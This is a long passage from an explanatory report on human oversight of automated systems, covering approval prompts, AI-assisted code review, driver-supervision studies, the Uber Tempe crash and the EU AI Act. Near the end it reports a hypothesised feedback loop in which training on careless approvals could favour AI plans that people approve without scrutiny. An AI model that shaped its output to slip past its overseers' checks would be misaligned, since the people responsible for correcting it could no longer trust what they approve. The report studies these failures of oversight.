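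Twenty people used each of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
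| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information made people considerably better at refusing unsafe requests. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

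The better prompts also took about twice as long as the shortest one. Someone who receives 100 requests a day would spend 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence display. A worker with an output target might still click through the better prompt. The experiment did not test this, since 12 decisions are too few to produce much approval fatigue. Unsafe requests are also much rarer in ordinary use than the experiment's one in two, which should make people more likely to miss them.

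### Code review under an output target

Programmers at most software companies submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can review and approve before it is merged into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

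The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI was probably responsible for only part of the increase. In their main estimate, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI. The typical pull request also became larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

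The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning a written comment from a person, fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages make the reviewers look more negligent than they were. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end of the period. Reviewers did as much careful work as before, but most of the additional pull requests weren't reviewed carefully. The number with a substantive human review rose from roughly 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but silently approved about twice as many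 as before.

The target rewarded silent approval, even if nobody intended it to. It counted merged changes, so a reviewer who held one up reduced a colleague's total, and a thoughtful comment added nothing to her own. The study by He and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers felt this pressure, and the doubled workload alone could explain the silent approvals.

Yet the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as "essentially flat", although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature.

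The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate, and so does a careful one whose colleagues write good code. The company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the rate no longer reflects anyone's judgement. The small decline is equally hard to interpret, because a change can remain unmerged when a reviewer rejects it or when its author abandons it.

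Reverts and bug fixes are more informative because they depend on what happens after the merge. If reviewers had suddenly begun to let through many serious and obvious errors, developers should have had to undo more changes, so the steady rates are reasonable evidence that this did not happen. But somebody has to notice a defect before anyone can revert it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to understand causes trouble only when someone needs to change it. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of this code was less than six months old when the study ended.

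The rates may also have stayed steady because the lost human reviews had not been catching much, or because the automated reviewers caught the same errors. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a company can lose much of its human scrutiny without any change in the figures managers commonly watch.

It is less clear that reviewers are more lenient towards AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to receive a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The decline in review therefore seems to have come from the growing volume of work rather than from special trust in AI.

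Other studies have mixed results on how closely people review code written with AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those written by people, but were merged faster. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Some of the difference between studies may come from the tasks people give AI, since small, well-defined changes need less discussion.

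Results also depend on how researchers count comments, because a large change can receive more comments than a small one and still get less scrutiny per line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and found that comments per thousand lines on pull requests that used AI had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level. This need not contradict the other results. People were also less likely to review changes that used AI, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But comments per thousand lines also fell on other pull requests, to 46% of the earlier level, even though the share that someone reviewed stayed at about 80%.

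## What instructions, training and reminders achieve

Changing targets, staffing or override rules costs money, so organisations are tempted to tell people to be more careful instead. They can instruct people to check the machine's work, train them in how it fails, or remind them to pay attention. These measures may change people's posture, meaning visible behaviour such as where they look and whether their hands are on the controls. They may also change what people know about the machine. But the aim is better detection, which means recognising the machine's errors in time to act on them.

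The claim that telling people to stay vigilant fails could mean that the instruction makes no difference, or that it helps but people still miss too many errors. Showing that it makes no difference requires comparing people who received the instruction with people who did not, and several of the best-known studies did not include this comparison. There is much better evidence that instructed people still miss many errors.

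### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported test-track experiments by the carmaker Volvo. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that seemed to steer itself and follow another car at a constant distance. The researchers simulated this highly reliable system with help from a safety driver in the back seat.

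Before the drive, the participants learned that the system had limits and that they had to supervise it continuously and intervene for hazards such as potholes or objects in the lane. Sixteen of them read this in written instructions, and 60 had more detailed classroom training. During the drive, anyone who looked away for too long or too often received a message to watch the road, and a more insistent one if they ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

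After half an hour, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The automation did not brake or give a warning, so the driver had about three seconds to steer or brake. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

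In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to study the same drivers' reactions. Drivers who had to hold the wheel did not respond any earlier than the others, and about as many of them crashed.

The training had not changed what drivers expected in the situation that mattered. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. A driver could probably have listed the system's limits correctly after the class and still have expected it to avoid the bag, because she had since watched it succeed for 30 minutes.

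Drivers' accounts of what they expected are not very reliable after a crash, because someone who has just driven into a bag needs to explain why they did nothing. The finding that only drivers with high trust in the system crashed has the same problem, since they rated their trust afterwards. The video is better evidence. Drivers who crashed were generally later than the others at every stage, from the first look of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. They seem to have recognised too late that they had to act, which fits what they said.

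Watching the road still makes a difference. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another analysis of these experiments, which found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Staring fixedly ahead and responding slowly to the reminders also predicted higher risk. The reminders therefore did not make all drivers equally attentive.

All 76 drivers received both instructions and reminders, so the experiments cannot show whether more would have crashed without them. A carmaker can still conclude that these measures are not enough, since more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object they had been told in training to expect.

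### Why a request to take over worked better

A driver supervising a car has to work out for herself when it needs help. In later experiments, the car issued a take-over request, telling the driver to resume control, before the same kind of event, and nobody crashed, according to *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn's 2022 doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology.

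By the standards of the earlier experiments, these drivers were less ready to drive. The car took full responsibility for driving until it issued the request, so they did not have to watch the road or hold the wheel. For up to 15 seconds after a request, they looked at the road less than they would in ordinary driving. But they knew that they were now driving, whereas a driver in the earlier experiments could be looking straight at the obstacle and still believe that the car would deal with it.

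This comparison does not isolate the effect of the request, because the two kinds of automation also differed in what drivers had to do beforehand, and those who received a request were already driving manually when they had to deal with the obstacle. The result shows that people can respond well after a period of automation if they get clear notice in time, but not that a last-second alarm would have prevented the 21 crashes.

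A car can issue a take-over request only if it detects that it is approaching its limits. In the earlier experiments, the automation could not detect the object, so nothing would have triggered a request. The same difficulty arises with an AI system that gives a wrong answer confidently. Warnings help only with problems the machine can detect, and the supervisor is there partly to catch the others.

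### How drivers' attention changes over four weeks

The test-track drives lasted half an hour, but people use such systems for years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, has studied longer use with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by lending volunteers camera-equipped cars for a month.

One of these trials involved ten drivers of a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane but requires the driver to stay attentive. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The researchers corrected these figures after finding errors in how they had coded the video. With only ten drivers,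 the exact multiples are unreliable, but the increase was large.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same analysis to three groups of S90 drivers, 29 people in all. In two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group was highly distracted throughout. One of the groups may include drivers from the first trial, which would make this a less independent replication of the rise found there.

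Unlike the others, the group that was distracted from the start had been recruited because they drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. Their cars also had newer software, with changes to the lane-centring and the attention reminders. Reagan and colleagues suggest that frequent use on suitable roads may have made these drivers relax sooner. This is plausible, since someone who drives long distances on highways sees the system succeed more often in a week than an occasional user does in a month. But the trial cannot separate the effects of the drivers, the roads and the software.

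All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. The vigilance decrement appears within a single session, but much of this change took weeks, so an instructor who tests drivers at the end of a training day will not see it. The trials did not compare instructions or measure crashes. The cars required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so the trials do not show how much worse drivers would have behaved without that requirement.

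### Learning to satisfy a reminder

A reminder might keep working after people have forgotten their training, because it recurs whenever their attention lapses. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, tested this with 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each received half an hour of instruction in a parked Tesla Model 3 and an hour of training on the road, then drove the car for a month.

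Tesla's Autopilot used a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel to infer whether the driver was paying attention. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car displayed a message instructing the driver to apply a little. If the driver did not respond, the warnings became more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. She could prevent this without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or turning a dial on the wheel.

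IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers received 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%.

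Camera footage from the periods around the alerts showed that, as the weeks passed, drivers looked away from the road more, did more unrelated things and had both hands off the wheel more often. They answered the initial reminder about half a second faster than in the first week, but took their hands off the wheel again sooner once it stopped. A manager who saw only the escalations would wrongly think that drivers had become much more attentive.

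These drivers had learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond. They had adapted to a system that penalized them for ignoring a reminder, but not for ignoring the road between reminders.

The study has clear limits. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and Tesla updated the software several times during the trial. The researchers examined behaviour only during the alerts and for 10 seconds before and after them, so the results do not describe the whole drive. The study also had no group without reminders, which might have been even less attentive.

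Mueller and colleagues conclude that, because the reminders taught people to respond quickly, a system that measured attention better might teach them to pay more attention. With a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, for example, it would be harder to stop the reminders by just nudging the wheel. But the drivers in the Volvo experiments were already looking at the obstacle. A better sensor could more reliably keep a driver's eyes on the road and still leave her expecting the car to brake.

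### Ordering people to verify

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, gave different instructions to otherwise similar students in the experiment that compared people working alone with pairs. The 144 students used the same kind of flight simulation and fallible aid as those in the earlier study, and they too knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

Each student received one of three kinds of training. Some heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others heard that they must check them. A third group heard that they must and also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

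| What the training said | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and this is how people come to make errors | 2.59 |

Skitka reports that only the training about errors significantly reduced commission errors. Students who received it followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those told only that they could check. The order to verify, the word on the screen and the presence of a second person had no significant effect. Professional pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias in a parallel simulation, though no pilots flew alone for comparison.

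The order to verify may have had some effect. People who received it followed about 0.5 fewer wrong instructions on average than people told only that they could check. With 32 individuals or pairs in each training group, a rough calculation puts the true effect anywhere from a slight increase to a reduction of nearly 1.5. By the same calculation, training about errors reduced commission errors by between 0.4 and 2.1 compared with permission to check. Skitka reports that this training was also significantly better than the order, but that is less certain because the number of errors varied widely within each group.

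The failure of the "Verify" prompt is easier to understand, because the prompt appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, and so didn't help people decide which ones to doubt. A person who has seen it beside many correct instructions has good reason to stop paying attention to it. A warning that appeared only with doubtful instructions would have been more informative, but it would have required a machine that could identify them.

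None of these methods significantly reduced omission errors. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. One likely reason is that a person can learn to look at the gauge whenever the aid tells her to do something, but she gets no such cue when the aid fails to announce an event. Even if she knows about omission errors, she still has to divide the same limited attention between the gauges and the steering.

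Even the students who learned about both kinds of error followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although the contrary evidence was on the same screen and they knew it was accurate. The training improved detection, but not nearly enough for a job in which a single commission error can be disastrous. The students also did the short experiment immediately after the training, and nobody tested whether they still checked more a month later. The IIHS trials with drivers suggest that the benefit might not last.

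### Practice and the experience of failure

Singh and colleagues (2001) found that more manual practice on simulated flight tasks did not prevent people from becoming complacent when they later supervised automation. Practising a task by hand makes people better at the task, but it gives them no experience of the automation's errors and no habit of looking for them. They also still have to divide their attention once the automation is on.

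Practice at catching errors is more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to failures of a diagnostic aid during training. These participants later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's diagnoses than those without that experience. The experiment had only 24 participants, too few for a good estimate of how many wrong decisions the extra checking would prevent.

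Hearing about failures and experiencing them may therefore have different effects. The drivers in the Volvo experiments had heard that the car might not react to an object in the lane, but they had never seen this happen until they had to deal with it. A trainee who has watched an aid make a convincing mistake knows better what such a mistake looks like and has more reason to expect another. But Riley's experiments with students suggest that experiencing failure does not always make people more careful.

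In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The evidence supports this if "prevent" means eliminate, but some training does help. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about them, and Bahner and colleagues found that experiencing failures led people to check more. Both methods were more specific than an appeal to be vigilant, because they showed people what the machine's errors were like or how people come to accept them.

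### Programmers who knew that passing tests proved little

People who review an AI agent's code often rely on automated tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when reviewers know that these tests are incomplete. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Participants could read, run and change the agent's code, and it had to pass a set of tests before they submitted it. In the introductory instructions, the researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

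The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, the code failed the tests, and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

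In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than rely on the tests, such as reading the code or running it on an example. Everyone received the instructions, so it is unknown whether they caused this. But many of the extra checks could not have found the defect. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they investigated a plausible problem that was not the actual one.

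One task shows why general checks were not enough. The code had to calculate a customer's balance from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example did not reveal this, and neither would a careful test of cancelled charges. A participant had to think of testing refunds, for example with a charge followed by a refund of the same amount, which should leave a balance of zero. In five tasks, participants did produce a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

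Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The second round went considerably better:

| Share of tasks with a silent defect in which participants | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| did any check beyond the required tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| checked something relevant to the requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
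| recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

People's checks were more successful in the second round, but there was no clear evidence that they checked more often. The increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, while the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not. Everyone saw the results of the first round, so the improvement may have come from that feedback or from practice with this kind of task. One participant reported suspecting a trap and checking more thoroughly after failing a task. That suspicion was justified in this experiment, where the agent's code was wrong in four tasks out of six, but a reviewer at work, who sees mostly correct code, would have much less reason to stay suspicious.

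Participants' average confidence rating on the tasks with silent defects hardly changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. Feedback may have improved detection without making people better at judging when they had missed something. An employer could not have found the faulty solutions by asking participants which ones they were unsure about.

Programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to how many defects programmers would catch in other code.

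The experiment also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. Overall it did not. Participants fixed 38.9% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after. But the timing seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task right after the failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between.

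Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the visible failure made people more alert and that this effect faded after a single success. They call the evidence suggestive, and it calls for caution because the group with a correct task in between had only six people. Fading alertness would also explain only a return to about 39%, the rate before any visible failure, and this group's rate fell far below that. Perhaps the correct task reassured them so much that they checked less than at the start, but with so few people, chance and differences between the tasks are at least as likely to explain the result.

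Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment. Some had not noticed that they were accepting output without evaluating it, and a warning might have helped them. Another, who did this knowingly, called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. That person already knew the machine could be wrong and would learn nothing from being told again.

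## How oversight based on individual discipline erodes

Many organisations treat oversight as a matter of personal discipline. They require somebody to review the machine's output carefully, then depend on that person to keep doing it. Checking takes time every day, but its benefit is visible only on the rare day when it finds something serious.

Suppose a hospital requires a pharmacist to compare every order prepared by software with the patient's record. Each comparison takes two minutes, so a day's 150 orders take five hours. One busy afternoon she skips the comparison for a familiar drug, and nothing goes wrong. A few months later she skips it for all familiar drugs, and a new colleague learns the job by watching her. The manager sees shorter queues and still a signature on every order. When a wrong dose reaches a patient, the hospital disciplines whoever signed for it and reminds everyone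 else of the rule. The pharmacists still have 150 orders a day, so the shortcuts soon return.

### Three accounts of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures behind this kind of erosion in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers try to cut costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary. People can usually tell when money or energy is running out, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but it has to continue indefinitely because the other pressures do.

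Rasmussen also explained why back-up safeguards tend to decay. If several people guard against the same accident, one of them can stop checking without any visible effect, because the others still catch the errors. The safety of a shortcut therefore depends on which checks other people have already dropped, and the person taking it may not know which those are.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, which the design was not supposed to allow. Engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and came to expect it. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures while their idea of normal changed, though people often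 use her term for any bad habit that spreads. A manager does something similar to the engineers if he notices that reviewers spend 30 seconds on each case without complaints and plans next year's staffing around that pace.

Erik Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2009) describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off that applies to ordinary work as well as to accidents. People rarely have time to be as thorough as they could be, so they rely on informal rules such as "this is normally fine" or "someone else will check it later". These rules save time and usually work. But if an author relies on the reviewer to find mistakes and the reviewer assumes the author has already looked for them, nobody checks.

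Researchers have tested these accounts only to a limited extent. Kim Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen (2006) derived predictions from Rasmussen's work and compared them with the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000, which killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. The predictions fitted the case well. The utility's staff were supposed to measure the chlorine in the water every day, but for years they had often skipped the measurement and logged invented figures. However, Vicente and Christoffersen chose a case that had ended in disaster, so their study cannot show how many utilities faced similar pressures and stayed safe.

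Vaughan's history gives detailed evidence of what happened at NASA, but it doesn't show how common the process is. Experiments have firmly established that people make more mistakes when they hurry, which supports part of Hollnagel's principle. The principle is much harder to test as an explanation of accidents, because after any accident you can say that someone wasn't thorough enough. Hollnagel and Dekker made the same objection to the word "complacency".

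Studies of automation support some steps in this sequence. Drivers became less attentive over a month of using partial automation, and reviewers at one software company examined a smaller share of the code as its volume grew. But no study described here follows an organisation from a new rule through a decline in checking to an accident and a repeated reminder, so the full sequence is a plausible interpretation of many cases.

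### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the automation failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the trip from video, phone records and the car's data.

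Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds while passing the place where the crash later happened. On the second lap, she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

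Uber had trained its operators for this situation. The training lasted at least three weeks and included exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and the penalty for using a phone while driving was dismissal. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the automation on and had never been reprimanded. She had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but the criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

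A camera in each car pointed at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. Uber could not document how often it made spot-checks, and said it usually made them only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a video of Vasquez before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Finding so many violations with so little checking should have raised doubts about the rule itself, but Uber still made little use of the cameras.

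Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each of its self-driving test cars. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet made recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a safeguard and worsened the effects of Uber's poor supervision of its operators.

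It is uncertain how much a second person would have helped. In Skitka's experiments, pairs made as many automation-related errors as people working alone, and Uber's second operator had other work to do. But few people would stream a television show next to a colleague, and the NTSB noted that having a second operator also reminded the first of their responsibilities.

Uber's engineers had also weakened the other safeguards. The automation detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. When it detected an imminent collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable.

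The Volvo's own emergency braking was off, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The engineers had technical reasons for each decision, but each one left more to the operator. Meanwhile, managers gave her more to do and seldom checked how she did it. This fits Rasmussen's point about safeguards that depend on each other. Nobody had reviewed the earlier videos, so it is unknown whether Vasquez's own attention had declined gradually. The case is therefore clearer evidence of how a company came to depend on one person's discipline than of how that discipline eroded.

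### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture contributed. It also cited weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminally charging Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports.

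Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, a person in it can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, even if that person had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen without anyone intending it, because investigators can easily identify the person at the controls, while the decisions that made the accident likely may involve dozens of people over several years.

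Elish developed the idea from a few high-profile accidents and the media coverage of them, so it describes a pattern without showing how often blame falls on the wrong person. Vasquez is also a difficult example because she controlled her phone, though not the software, the staffing or the use of the cameras. One can hold her responsible for watching a show and still think Uber should have expected some operators to do so, especially after it had caught 18 others using their phones.

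Blaming the operator also affects what an organisation learns. If Uber had concluded only that it had employed a careless driver, it could have dismissed her and repeated the phone rule. It went further after internal and external reviews. When testing resumed in December 2018, two people rode in each car, the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber had previously removed the second operator and turned off the emergency braking.

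### Opposite rules for similar missile defences

An organisation can also decide in advance how far its people should defer to a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both find and track incoming aircraft and missiles, and can fire without human input. But the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to its sailors.

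During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. A Defense Science Board review found fault with Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. Other critics said Patriot training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. These operators formally had the final decision, but their training and experience had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

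On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help to identify each radar contact. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, and that their duties required "total commitment". This preference for human judgement had not prevented disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

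The comparison is suggestive at best, because the incidents happened in different wars and Kahn and colleagues do not say how many decisions each system's operators got right. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the shootdown, so it may partly reflect lessons from that incident. Still, the two cases show that neither trusting a machine by default nor distrusting it by default is safe on its own. The manual advised sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right identification signal, so distrusting the equipment would not necessarily have made them slower to fire.

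### A legal duty to support awareness

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. One requirement is that the people overseeing a system be able "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output, called automation bias in the act. High-risk uses include some in education, asylum and criminal proceedings.

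This duty does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the act places the duty to make awareness of the bias possible only on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A provider can write a good manual and design a clear display, but it does not decide how many cases a caseworker has to finish each day. The act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence, but does not require them to make those people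 aware of the bias.

The requirement is also hard to enforce. To prove that an official relied too much on a system, a regulator would often have to know what the right decision was. In an asylum case, for example, there may be no independent answer to compare the official's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards accompanying the act refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

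Learning about the bias helped Skitka's students, though not nearly enough. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret, disregard and override a system's output, as well as be aware of the bias. The danger is that a provider will choose the cheapest option and just add a warning, which users soon learn to ignore.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies assign to them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of its software by saying that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong. Green proposed that an agency should first have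 to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review both.

Human oversight sometimes helps, as when child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode some of their tool's wrong scores. Green's proposal also has a drawback, because an agency that waits for evidence may keep making worse decisions than it would with the software. But he does not have to show that oversight always fails. An agency that relies on human review to make an algorithm acceptable should be able to say how many errors its reviewers catch, not just that it has reviewers.

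### Sign-offs and approvals for AI systems

Companies that write software with AI often give the final decision to an experienced person. Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers need more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). Such a rule probably catches some errors, since a senior engineer is more likely to recognise a bad design.

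How many mistakes a senior engineer's review catches depends largely on how much time she has. If her share of the changes doubles, as it did for reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied, she has to delay her colleagues' work or sign more quickly. Either way, the record shows that a senior engineer approved every change. The newspaper column does not say whether Amazon gives its engineers extra time for reviews.

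Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate their work to an AI agent get less practice in gathering evidence and questioning conclusions, the skills they need to supervise it. They also have to approve a long series of actions that the agent produces faster than they can examine. Developers and policymakers tell users to double-check the results but rarely give them the means to do it well.

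Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approval could affect future AI systems. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans without examining them, and developers count these approvals as successes, training may favour plans that people approve without thinking. Later versions would then be harder to oversee, even for users who started out attentive. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it in a deployed system.

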